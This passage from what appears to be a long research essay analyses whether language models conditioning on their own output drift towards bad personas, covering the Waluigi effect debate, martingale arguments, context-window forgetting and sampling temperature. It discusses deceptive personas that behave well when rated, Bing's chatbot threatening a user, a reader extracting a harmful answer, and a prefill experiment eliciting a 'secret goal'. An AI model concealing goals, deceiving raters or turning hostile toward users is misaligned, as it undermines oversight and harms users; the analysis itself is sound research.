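Strong enough feedback can make the ordinary update work. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with five options, varied how often the experts and the feedback were wrong, and found sharp thresholds. A learner using the ordinary update eventually did as well as the experts on one side of a threshold, but on the other it could pick an option at random and repeat it indefinitely. In one such case, it was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 rounds.

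With the slot machines, a predictor that has settled on a wrong machine plays it 60% of the time and the best one 10% of the time. Its own plays therefore add (0.6 − 0.1) × log 6 = 0.90 nats per round, on average, to the log-odds of the wrong machine against the best one. The payouts subtract only 0.38 nats, so the predictor stays settled on the wrong machine. The payouts would outweigh the plays if they misled less than one time in seven, instead of one in four. Less reliable experts also make it easier for the payouts to outweigh the plays, because the predictor's own choices then count as weaker evidence.

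Conditioning on one's own words is also harmless if the text already contains whatever the experts knew. If the prompt states that the prize is on the left, writing "left" adds no information. The same is true if the writers in the training data knew nothing that the predictor doesn't, since their words then carried no hidden information. Ortega and colleagues expect the two updates to differ little for language models when the surrounding text reveals what a writer knew, and greatly when the text is ambiguous and the model can't check.

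### Changing the training

A network trained on plain text has no label that separates its own words from other people's, so Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method, which they call counterfactual teaching. The network predicts an expert's next output, samples an output of its own, and adds its own output to the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done at that point. The trainer scores the network's prediction by its log loss on the expert's choice, then discards that choice before continuing. The network's predictions of the world's responses are scored with the usual log loss. In the two-box example, the network would write "left" in many runs and find a frog in half of them, so it would learn to give the prize a 50% probability after writing "left".

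The method needs an expert who can respond to the network's own histories, which recordings can't do. If the network writes "left" where the recorded expert wrote "right", the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that begins with "left" doesn't help, because its expert may have known a different fact. More recordings don't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

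Later researchers on imitation learning accepted the diagnosis and looked for other remedies. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a second model to infer the hidden fact from data the learner collects through its own actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert can see from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner can see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also allows the hidden facts to change over time.

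Douglas and colleagues showed that training a model on the results of its own attempts can sometimes correct the error without an expert. Their small transformer learned from records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and the other five varied from game to game. The experts always knew the code, so the model learned to predict success after its own moves as well. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between its forecast of success and the true chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of opening the padlock hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training couldn't reveal the five varying settings. Chatbot developers also train models on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces the same error, but they tested the idea only on small games.

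### Signs of the error in language models

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the language model Gemma 3 12B questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked for a final answer, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most versions they also supplied advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. Gemma was also more confident in its first answer when that answer was visible. The corrected update would ignore the first answer, because it contains no information the model didn't already have. The ordinary update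 would produce the observed result, but so would a habit of consistency acquired in post-training, and Kumaran and colleagues describe a drive to stay consistent.

Errors in longer answers also cluster. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model tested and 1.71 in a larger one. The model's uncertainty about its next word jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within a token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. This resembles the two-box example, where the predictor's uncertainty disappears as soon as it has written "left". But unsupported claims would cluster in answers about obscure subjects even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims,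 which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Adjusting the model's word choices after an error cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, but the adjustment used the stronger model's probabilities and so may have brought in some of that model's knowledge.

A model could apply the corrected update only if it could tell its own words from someone else's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that a base model, which has had no post-training, was about equally uncertain about the next word whether it was reading its own text or another model's. Post-trained models were less uncertain when reading their own text. In the OLMo 3 family, the base model did not show this difference, which appeared in the first stage of post-training. One post-trained model could also report, when asked, that somebody else had written the opening of its answer.

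Post-trained models have some of the information that the correction requires, but the experiments don't show that they use it to correct anything. Recognising its own text makes a model more certain about the next word. Some of that certainty is justified, because post-trained models often settle on a topic before they write the first word and can then predict their own next words well. What the model will write next is a question about the persona, and its own text is good evidence about that. The measurements of uncertainty don't separate this justified certainty from unjustified certainty about the world.

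## Does self-conditioning pull a model towards a badly behaved persona?

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that a long enough conversation with a language model will end with a badly behaved character. Waluigi is the scheming rival of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's video games. Readers soon found a mistake in the argument, and Nardo accepted the correction. Another version of the argument, which relies on language models' limited memory, is mathematically sound, but real chatbots may not satisfy its assumptions.

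### A good character and its impostor

In Nardo's example, a character named Bob assures Alice that croissants are terrible. Bob may be sincere, but someone who found this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and is hiding it from a tyrannical regime. A good predictor therefore has to give some weight to a sincere Bob, whom Nardo calls the luigi, and some to a Bob who is pretending, the waluigi. For a chatbot, the corresponding pair is a helpful assistant and a character who only acts like one.

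The Waluigi effect proper is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. Nardo gives several reasons. Texts that state a rule often go on to show somebody breaking it. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but reversing the character's values takes very little. Stories tend to pair a hero with an opposite. If these reasons are right, the bad persona has a sizeable prior weight.

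Nardo also conjectures, tentatively, that bad personas are "attractor states", and that a single bad line is enough for a long conversation to end up in one. The bad persona sometimes does things that the good one never would, such as declaring a love of croissants. The predictor averages the two, so each new message has some chance of containing such a declaration. If one appears, the good persona's weight falls to zero and can't recover. No message can do the same to the bad persona, because it imitates the good one and might have written anything the good one would.

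Nardo's evidence was a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude or rebellious and never turned friendly again. "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite," Nardo wrote. A rude reply therefore rules out the polite persona, but a polite reply is consistent with both.

We can't tell from these conversations whether the conjecture is true. An ideal predictor whose expected weights never change would also stay with the bad persona once a run had revealed it. The conjecture differs in how many runs go bad, which we can't estimate from conversations picked for their bad behaviour. The users' messages were also part of the text and could have shifted the odds. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* describes a conversation in which the chatbot told the writer Ben Thompson that he was not a good person and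 threatened to block him, but Thompson had been provoking it.

### Why the chance of a bad turn stops at one half

In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, one reader objected that a chance of a bad turn at every step doesn't make a bad turn certain, because each good message lowers the chance at the next step. Another reader gave an example in which the good persona always writes A, the bad persona writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start with equal weights.

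After n messages that are all A, the bad persona's weight is

2⁻ⁿ / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1),

and the chance that the next message is B is half of that.

| Messages (n) | Good persona's weight if all n are A | Chance that the next message is then B | Runs with a B among the first n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 5.6% | 43.8% |
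| 5 | 97.0% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The last column rises towards 50% and levels off there because the chance of a B roughly halves with each further A, so half of all runs never contain a B. If the chance stayed at 25% per message, only 0.3% of runs would get through 20 messages without one. The first reader pointed out that a bad turn would be certain only if the good persona had a prior weight of zero, and giving it zero weight assumes the conclusion.

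A further comment made the same point with strings of zeros and ones. One program prints only zeros, another tosses a fair coin for each digit, and an ideal Bayesian gives them even weights. The probability that the Bayesian's own output begins with n zeros is

½ · 1 + ½ · 2⁻ⁿ = (1 + 2⁻ⁿ) / 2.

Sampling one digit at a time gives the same answer, because self-conditioning assigns every text the same probability as drawing a source once and keeping it does. The probability is 75% for one digit and 50.05% for ten, and it never falls below one half. According to the comment, Nardo's argument would therefore not apply to Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method in which every computer program is a possible source of the data.

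The even weights aren't essential. If the bad persona starts with a weight of b and misbehaves in a fraction ε of its messages, the chance that it has misbehaved within n messages is

b · [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ],

which never exceeds b. A bad persona with a prior weight of 1% can therefore spoil at most 1% of runs, however long they are.

### Slow gains and sudden losses

Nardo replied that "attractor" might be the wrong word. The intended point was that the good persona's weight can grow only slowly and its gains can be reversed, while the bad persona's weight can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there.

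This accurately describes the example, but the expected change is still zero, because the likely small gains balance the less likely large losses. From even weights, the good persona gains 0.167 with probability 0.75 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.25, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.125. After ten As, the next message raises the good persona's weight by less than 0.0005 in 2,049 cases out of 2,050, and in the other case the weight drops from 0.999 to zero. Here too, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

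Nardo connected the argument to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This asymmetry affects how quickly runs settle, not how often they settle on each persona. When the good persona writes the run, each A adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to its log-odds, and its probability reaches 99% after seven messages. When the bad persona writes the run, the first B rules out the good persona, and that B comes after two messages on average.

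The argument would also apply to a good persona. Several readers proposed reversing it by giving the model a villain who is secretly kind and waiting for an act of kindness to reveal the truth. By Nardo's reasoning, that conversation would be certain to end well. The supposed attractor is whichever persona can imitate the other, and in either case an ideal predictor gives that persona no more than its prior weight.

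Another reader questioned whether one bad act could rule out the good persona, since fiction has good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo guessed that such characters have little weight. If the two personas started with equal weight and the good one wrote a B once in a hundred messages, a single B would reduce the good persona's weight to 2% instead of zero, and it could recover.

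### What the concession leaves open

Nardo told the readers that "you might be right about the maths actually". *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up of 20 March 2023, states explicitly that if a model updates its weights by Bayes' rule and has an infinite context window, the expected change in every weight is zero, so the weights are martingales.

In the comments, Nardo also suggested that the example was unrealistic, because training would have eliminated a bad persona that misbehaves half the time and left only deceptive ones that each misbehave after a particular phrase. But this changes only when the evidence arrives. If the predictor writes the phrase itself, the bad persona's weight may then go up or down, but the expected value of that weight stays the same. If a user writes the phrase, the predictor is no longer conditioning only on its own output.

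A hidden persona could still be dangerous if its prior weight were large. The post argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that human raters like, can't remove a persona that behaves well whenever it is rated. Readers answered that a persona with even a slightly higher chance of a bad reply would lose weight in this training. A perfect imitator would earn the same rewards as the good persona, so the training would not favour it either. This dispute is about the persona's weight at the start of a run, which the martingale property does not determine.

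The concession also allows that the source texts may tend to end badly. One commenter asked why a model's personas should include one that stays good forever. Suppose every character in the training texts had a 1% chance of turning bad after each message, and none ever recovered. Then 63% of runs would turn bad within 100 messages, and eventually all would. An ideal predictor would reproduce these figures without any drift in its weights, because a character who is good for eighty messages and then turns bad counts as one persona. Self-conditioning would not add to the tendency already in the texts.

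How often texts turn bad is therefore an empirical question, and the readers disagreed about it. One thought that stories reveal a good character to be a villain more often than the reverse. Another observed that authors usually leave clues before a twist, so a twist is less likely after a passage without clues. A third expected the pull towards bad characters to mostly disappear once the training data included many conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful or corrects its small lapses. Any such effect would come from changing the mixture of sources.

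### A predictor that forgets

A better argument for Nardo's conclusion relies on the limited context window. It assumes that the predictor sees only the last ten messages and that the bad persona writes only Bs after its first B. A commenter justified the second assumption by saying that an impostor has no motive to keep pretending once exposed.

If the predictor produces only As at first, the window fills with ten of them, and the bad persona's weight falls to 1/(2¹⁰ + 1) = 1/1,025. With unlimited memory, an eleventh A would lower the weight further, but here it pushes the first A out of the window, so the predictor still sees ten As and the weight doesn't change. Because the chance of a B then stays at 1/2,050 per message, a B is certain to appear eventually. That B rules out the good persona, and the bad persona then produces more Bs, so the window always contains at least one from then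 on.

| Messages written | Runs turned bad, unlimited memory | Runs turned bad, window of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| 100 | 50% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.6% |

The weights are no longer a martingale. When the window holds ten As, the good persona's weight can still fall to zero, but another A can't raise it, so its expected weight falls by about 0.0005 per message. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* describes the weights under a finite window as approximately martingale. That is true of a single step here, but over enough steps this small drift takes every run to the bad persona.

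Nardo illustrates the drift with the text 311101011. The 3 makes it unlikely that the source writes only zeros and ones. But anyone who knows the length of the window can predict that the weight on such a source will soon rise, when the 3 drops out of the window. An ideal predictor's weights never move in a direction we can foresee like this.

The follow-up also contains a general toy model with a friendly token, an unfriendly token and a blank that fills up short prompts. The good persona writes friendly tokens. The bad persona also writes friendly tokens, with an occasional unfriendly one, until an unfriendly token appears in the window. After that it writes only unfriendly tokens. The predictor applies Bayes' rule to whatever is in the window. Its next step depends only on the window's contents, so those contents form a Markov chain. Nardo shows that the chain ends with a window full of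 unfriendly tokens wherever it starts. This is the chain's only stationary distribution, meaning the only set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged.

If the bad persona has a prior weight of b and slips with probability ε, and the window holds k friendly messages, the chance of a bad turn at the next message is

ε · b(1 − ε)ᵏ / [(1 − b) + b(1 − ε)ᵏ].

This is greater than zero for every finite k, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the number ten.

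### How long the wait is

The time before a bad turn depends on the length of the window. In the A/B example, a run that has filled a 10-message window with As lasts another 2,050 messages on average. With a window of 20 messages it lasts about 2.1 million, and with a window of 100 about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Nardo remarks that a longer window makes absorbing states, which a run is unlikely ever to leave, "stickier". In this example it also makes the good persona last much longer.

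A more careful impostor can shorten the wait, because its good behaviour is weaker evidence against it. With a window of 1,000 messages, the average wait is about 2.3 million messages if the impostor slips once in 100 messages, and about 3,600 if it slips once in 800. The second figure is close to the minimum for this window and equal starting weights, because an impostor that slips even less often has fewer chances to reveal itself. So even an impostor with the best slip rate needs several windows' worth of further text, on average, to benefit from the predictor's forgetting.

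The predictor forgets nothing until the text outgrows its window. One commenter noted that bad characters seemed to emerge sooner than a limited window could explain. Another had never seen one emerge and suspected that people were picking out the striking cases. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* attributes Bing's outburst at Thompson to a conversation approaching the limit of its window. Lost text may well change a chatbot's behaviour, but the mechanism in the toy model is slow and would have had little time to act in a conversation that had only just reached the limit.

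The toy model also assumes that the oldest token disappears each time a new one arrives. Readers of the follow-up objected that chatbots seldom work this way. OpenAI's developer interface returned an error when a text was too long, so developers had to decide what to cut or summarise. Another reader showed that a small change to the deletion rule reverses the result. If the text starts with a token that makes the model behave well while it is visible, and deletion begins at the second position, that token never leaves the window and the model stays friendly for good.

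### Whether a bad turn is permanent

Forgetting favours the bad persona only if that persona never goes back to acting good. Suppose it keeps writing A or B with equal probability after its first B. Ten As in a row then push every B out of the window and restore the good persona's weight to 1,024/1,025. This takes 2,046 messages on average, and once the window is full of As, the next B takes 2,050 on average. Over a long run, the window therefore contains only As 2,050/4,096 = 50.05% of the time. This is exactly (1 + 2⁻¹⁰)/2, the chance that an ideal predictor starts with ten As. The run alternates between the personas without favouring either. Nardo's description of rude people, who are sometimes polite, fits this version better than the one in which every run ends in bad behaviour.

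Even a persona that intends to stay bad may not do so in a real model. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that language models compute their probabilities with the softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero. A bad persona can therefore always switch back, and how much of its time the model spends being bad depends on the rates of switching in each direction. If a good run turned bad once in 2,050 messages and a bad one recovered once in 100, the model would spend under 5% of its time being bad. The limited-memory argument shows only that the rate of turning bad is above zero.

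*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* concedes that runs can also get stuck in absorbing states other than bad personas, and that some of these are more likely. A model that has filled its window with "the dog and the dog and", or has written 2,048 zeros, will probably continue in the same way indefinitely. For this reason, Nardo accepted in a reply under the original post that bad turns "aren't inevitable". If a good run in the A/B example also had a 1 in 500 chance per message of falling into such a loop, about 80% of the runs that had filled their window with As would end in the loop and 20% with the bad persona.

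Readers also reported chatbots returning to normal. One got ChatGPT to give a single harmful answer, but further requests brought back the well-behaved assistant, though the reader hadn't tested this rigorously. Another had GPT-4 play a character based on collaborative online fiction and found that it soon mostly returned to its usual assistant's voice. *Persistent Personas?* measured personas fading in the same way over much longer dialogues. In these cases the models drifted towards the default character, which developers have trained to be helpful.

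Nardo replied by asking why a refusal after a harmful answer should count as the good persona's return, when a deceptive bad persona might have written it. That is a fair question about a single refusal. But if the good behaviour continues, each further message is evidence against any bad persona that was less likely than the good one to write it. The only bad persona that loses no weight is one that now writes exactly what the good one would, and as long as it does, its text is no worse than the good persona's.

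## Which departures from the ideal change the odds?

The expected weights stay constant because the predictor samples from the same predictive distribution, P, that it uses to update. Suppose that the next piece of text x arrives with some other probability Q(x), while the predictor updates as before. Leaving out the history h to keep the formula short, persona k's expected next weight is

wₖ · Σₓ Q(x) · pₖ(x) / P(x).

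The sum is 1 if Q equals P, but otherwise it can be larger or smaller. Q differs from P when a developer changes the sampling rule or somebody else writes the text. Errors in updating can also move the average, but wrong starting weights can't.

### Sampling at another temperature

Programs that run language models often alter the model's probabilities before drawing from them. The usual method is to set a temperature T, which makes the draw more or less random. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

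Q(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σᵧ P(y)^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours likely text, and a higher one evens out the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call temperature scaling pervasive in language models and cite the technical reports of GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral.

In the messaging example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and rescales them, so the predictor writes a polite first message with probability 0.9. It still updates as if it had sampled at temperature 1, so the steady persona's expected weight rises from 0.70 to 0.784, just as it would if the steady persona had written the message. The same happens at later messages, and 93% of runs settle on the steady persona.

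| Temperature | First message polite | Steady persona's average weight after it | Runs that settle on the steady persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 0.61 | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.78 | 93% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |

At temperature zero, the predictor always picks the most likely message (greedy sampling). Every message is then polite, and the steady persona's weight goes to 1 in every run. But the text doesn't read like the steady persona's writing, because that persona is rude a tenth of the time.

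At a temperature of 3, which is unusually high, every run settles on the surly persona, because even a predictor that is almost certain of the steady persona would write polite messages only 67.5% of the time. The evidence favours the steady persona on average only if polite messages make up at least 68.8% of the text.

A low temperature can help the persona that is behind. After a rude first message, the steady persona's weight is only 0.28, but the next message is still more likely to be polite (54%) than rude. A temperature of 0.5 therefore raises the steady persona's expected weight to 0.296. A low temperature reduces that expected weight only when the current weight is below 0.2, where rude messages become more likely than polite ones.

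Low temperatures can even favour a repetitive persona over a more probable one. Suppose a varied persona with weight 0.6 picks evenly among 100 greetings, including "Hello", while a repetitive one with weight 0.4 always writes "Hello". "Hello" then has a probability of 40.6%, and every other greeting has 0.6%. Greedy sampling picks "Hello", which raises the repetitive persona's weight to 0.985. At a temperature of 0.5, its expected weight is 0.96.

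The size of the effect also depends on how the program divides the text. Language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose a polite message has ten equally likely wordings, each with a 7.5% probability, and a rude message has only one, with a 25% probability. If the first token determines the tone and later tokens determine the wording, applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token makes a polite message 90% likely. Squaring the probabilities of the eleven complete messages would make it only 47% likely, and the steady persona's expected weight would fall to 0.55 instead of rising to 0.78.

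Better training doesn't remove these effects. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applies different temperatures to an artificial language whose probabilities are known exactly. This language stands in for a model that has learned its language perfectly. Only a temperature of 1 reproduces the original language.

### Cutting off rare text

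Temperature makes some tokens rarer without ruling any out, but other sampling rules exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often these rules would have excluded the tokens that human writers chose. On average across five open models, top-k sampling excluded 18% of the human choices with k = 10 and 8% with k = 50, and top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excluded about 4%.

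A cut-off like this can hide a persona completely. Suppose a hidden persona has a weight of 0.3 and writes like an ordinary one, except that 5% of its messages contain a telltale phrase. The predictor then gives the phrase a 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% chance of appearing in a message. If we treat plain and telltale messages as the only two options, a top-p rule with p = 0.95 keeps only the plain ones.

Each message without the phrase is slight evidence against the hidden persona. With the cut-off, no run ever contains the phrase, so the persona's weight falls in every run, from 0.3 at the start to 0.29 after one message, 0.13 after twenty and 0.003 after a hundred. Ordinary sampling would eventually produce the phrase in 30% of runs, but with the cut-off even a million runs would show no trace of the persona. It is still part of the mixture, and its weight jumps to 1 if someone else adds the phrase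 to the text.

### Urns with stronger feedback

We can also run Pólya's urn at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. An urn with seven red balls and three blue then gives red with probability 49/58, or 84%, instead of 70%.

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies urns in which a colour with k balls is drawn with probability proportional to kᵝ. If β is greater than 1, all but finitely many of the draws are of a single colour. If β is between 0 and 1, the shares even out. Drawing at temperature T gives β = 1/T, so even at a temperature of 0.99, every draw is eventually the same colour.

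In the ordinary urn, the colours settle into a lasting mix. If the chance of drawing a colour is instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, then starting from the same seven red balls and three blue, about 99% of runs reach a point after which every draw is red. In 26% of runs, no blue ball is ever drawn.

Excessive feedback changes how often each persona wins. Takeover alone isn't evidence of it, because an ideal predictor's runs also end with one persona. With ideal sampling, a persona that starts at a probability of 0.7 wins 70% of the time, whereas in the squared urn a colour that starts with 70% of the balls almost always wins.

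### Counting the evidence wrongly

If the predictor samples at temperature 1 but counts each message twice, it squares the probability each persona gives the message when it applies Bayes' rule. A polite message then raises the steady persona's weight from 0.70 to 0.922, and a rude one lowers it to 0.061. The expected weight is 0.75 × 0.922 + 0.25 × 0.061 = 0.707, slightly above the original 0.70.

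The direction of the change depends on the starting weight. Double counting lowers the steady persona's expected weight from 0.9 to 0.86 but raises it from 0.28 to 0.36, so this small rise doesn't mean that double counting favours the steady persona, or the leading one. The direction varies because weights can't go above 1 or below 0. At 0.9, counting a polite message twice increases the gain only from 0.05 to 0.08, because the weight is already close to 1, but counting a rude one twice increases the loss from 0.3 to 0.7. With mirror-image personas, one polite 90% of the time and the other 10%, there would be no drift from even weights.

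Counting each message as half a message also raises the expected weight, from 0.70 to 0.705. So the direction of a drift doesn't show whether a predictor overcounts or undercounts the evidence.

The expected change after the first message also doesn't always predict where runs end. With double counting, the steady persona's expected weight rises after that message, but only about 68% of runs settle on it.

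A predictor may also count messages differently depending on their position. If the first message counts fully and the second counts half, the steady persona's weight is 0.68 after a polite message and then a rude one, but 0.37 in the opposite order. The correct weight is 0.47 in both cases. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers often depend on order in this way, but argue that we should judge the fault by how much it adds to the log loss. Log loss is a fair measure of forecasting quality, but it is less useful for long runs, where a drift that adds almost nothing to the loss per message can build up, as it does when a predictor forgets text that has left its context window.

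### Text from users

In a chat, users write much of the text, and their messages are evidence about the persona too. Suppose users in the training conversations complained in 10% of their replies to the steady persona and 40% of their replies to the surly one. The predictor then gives a complaint probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. A complaint lowers the steady persona's weight from 0.70 to 0.37, and a reply without one raises it to 0.78.

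If users complain 19% of the time, the average weight stays at 0.70. The proof therefore still holds when others write some of the words, provided their messages occur with the probabilities the predictor forecasts. But a user who always complains lowers the weight to 0.37 and then to 0.13, and anyone who knows this user's habits can predict the fall.

Someone can also write the start of the model's reply. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its answer with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". They argue that it found a plausible secret goal in stories about dangerous AI, where this one is familiar, since nothing in its training would have rewarded it. The answer shows what follows from the inserted words, but not how often the model would write such words unprompted.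 Users can't repeat this experiment on every model. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that supply the start of a reply or change the temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling different companies' models.

### Wrong starting weights

Suppose the steady persona wrote 70% of the training conversations but the trained model gives it a weight of 0.5. The model's first message is polite with probability 0.65. A polite message raises the steady persona's weight to 0.692 and a rude one lowers it to 0.143, so the expected weight after the first message is 0.65 × 0.692 + 0.35 × 0.143 = 0.5.

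If the model starts with a weight of 50% on the steady persona when it should be 70%, the weights are still a martingale, and half of the runs settle on that persona. Conditioning on its own output neither corrects the error nor reveals it, so someone would have to compare the model's runs with the training data to find it. *Martingale Score* cites a possible real case, in which Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that language models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires on long series of coin flips, but started from a biased prior.

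Training penalises wrong weights only slightly. The error above adds at most 0.08 nats to the average log loss of a conversation, however long the conversation is. If a persona wrote one text in a thousand and the model gives it a weight of 1%, the average log loss rises by less than 0.007 nats per text. So training may leave large relative errors in the weights of rare personas.

There is evidence that training gets the probabilities about right in more common cases. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. For models without post-training that answered directly, the share of samples with the most common meaning was a good estimate of how often that answer was right. Their explanation is that if a model's shares were systematically wrong, a simple correction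 could lower its loss, and training tends to find simple corrections.

### After post-training

Post-training with reinforcement learning rewards some texts over others, so the model is no longer trained to match a mixture of sources. The usual form penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this form as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution.

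Suppose post-training triples the probability of a polite message relative to a rude one, and the run is one message long. The chance of a polite message rises from 75% to 90%. We can still write the new model as a mixture of two personas, but their weights and how often each is polite have changed. The steady persona now has a weight of 0.784 and is polite 96% of the time, and the surly persona has a weight of 0.216 and is polite 67% of the time. The steady persona's weight still becomes 0.84 after a polite message and 0.28 after a rude one. Averaged using the new message probabilities, these give the new starting weight of 0.784. Someone who still used the old starting weight of 0.70 would see an upward drift, although the weights are a martingale under the new model.

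The new weights no longer estimate how often each source wrote the training text, because they partly reflect what the trainers rewarded. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the match between how often a model gives an answer and how often that answer is correct. In a real model, there is also less reason to expect the mixture's components to resemble the original characters, though the model still gives a probability to every possible text.

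### The martingale that every sampler has

That is enough for a different martingale, which doesn't depend on personas or on Bayes' rule. Choose any event A that the finished text will settle, such as the tenth message being rude. The model's probabilities for the coming text imply a probability for A, and

P(A | h) = Σₓ P(x | h) · P(A | h, x).

The left side is the model's current probability for the event. The right side is the expected value of that probability after the model samples one more piece of text from its own distribution. The two are equal by the rules of probability, even for an untrained network.

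Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* for any quantity that has a finite average and can be calculated from the finished text. They use it to make estimates from samples more precise. Successive expectations of one fixed quantity form a Doob martingale, which *On Refined Versions of the Azuma-Hoeffding Inequality with Applications in Information Theory* (2011) defines in general terms.

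The event being forecast has to stay the same throughout. The predictor that counts messages twice gives the first message a 75% chance of being polite, and its forecast for the second averages 75.3%. These forecasts are about different messages, so the difference isn't a violation. From the start, the predictor's probabilities imply a 75.3% chance that the second message will be polite.

Altered sampling breaks the equality for the original model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the ideal predictor's probability of settling on the steady persona rises on average from 70% to 78.4%. But we can treat the predictor and its temperature setting together as a new model, whose probabilities do form a martingale. The new model's probability of settling on the steady persona starts at about 93%. It rises to 98.5% after a polite message, which has a 90% chance, and falls to 45% after a rude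 one, which has a 10% chance. The average is still about 93% (0.9 × 98.5% + 0.1 × 45%).

Re and colleagues also use the standard method for recovering the original averages from altered samples, which weights each text by its original probability divided by its altered probability. In the example, a polite first message gets a weight of 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 and a rude one gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The steady persona's average is then 0.9 × 0.83 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70 again. The method can't recover text that a cut-off has removed, because that text isn't in the samples to be reweighted.

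If a model's persona score drifts on average, either the score isn't the model's own probability of a fixed later event, or something other than the model's unaltered sampling produced the text. Suppose a researcher reads the ideal predictor's messages with a classifier that correctly models both personas' habits but starts from even weights. The classifier's average probability for the steady persona rises from 0.50 to 0.555 after one message and eventually to 0.70, entirely because of its starting weights.

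*Martingale Score* uses another language model to rate how strongly a piece of reasoning supports a claim. The ratings tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This is a reason to distrust the reasoning as a way of updating beliefs, but it doesn't contradict the martingale above, because the ratings aren't the reasoning model's probabilities of a later event.

Other measurements can drift for the same reason. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) discusses the finding that a model's uncertainty about each next token tends to grow as it generates more text. That uncertainty is not the probability of a fixed event, so it can grow even under unaltered sampling. Developers usually respond by excluding unlikely tokens, which can change the odds between personas.

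## Do trained transformers behave this way?

Small transformers trained on a short list of known hidden sources behave much like an ideal Bayesian predictor. When they generate text without a prompt, each run settles on one of the sources, and across runs the sources appear in about the right proportions. Large language models are harder to test because nobody knows their prior weights. Researchers have instead checked whether a model's forecasts or stated beliefs drift as it reads its own output, and they often do. These tests used coin flips, quiz answers and opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about personas.

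### Recovering a coin's prior

Aswadi and colleagues use a method called predictive Monte Carlo, in which a trained transformer generates many runs and each finished run is used to calculate a value that identifies its hidden source. The values from runs with an empty prompt show the transformer's prior over sources, and the values from runs with a given prompt show its posterior. The method needs only the transformer's output. It works because self-conditioning produces texts with the same probabilities as drawing a source once and keeping it.

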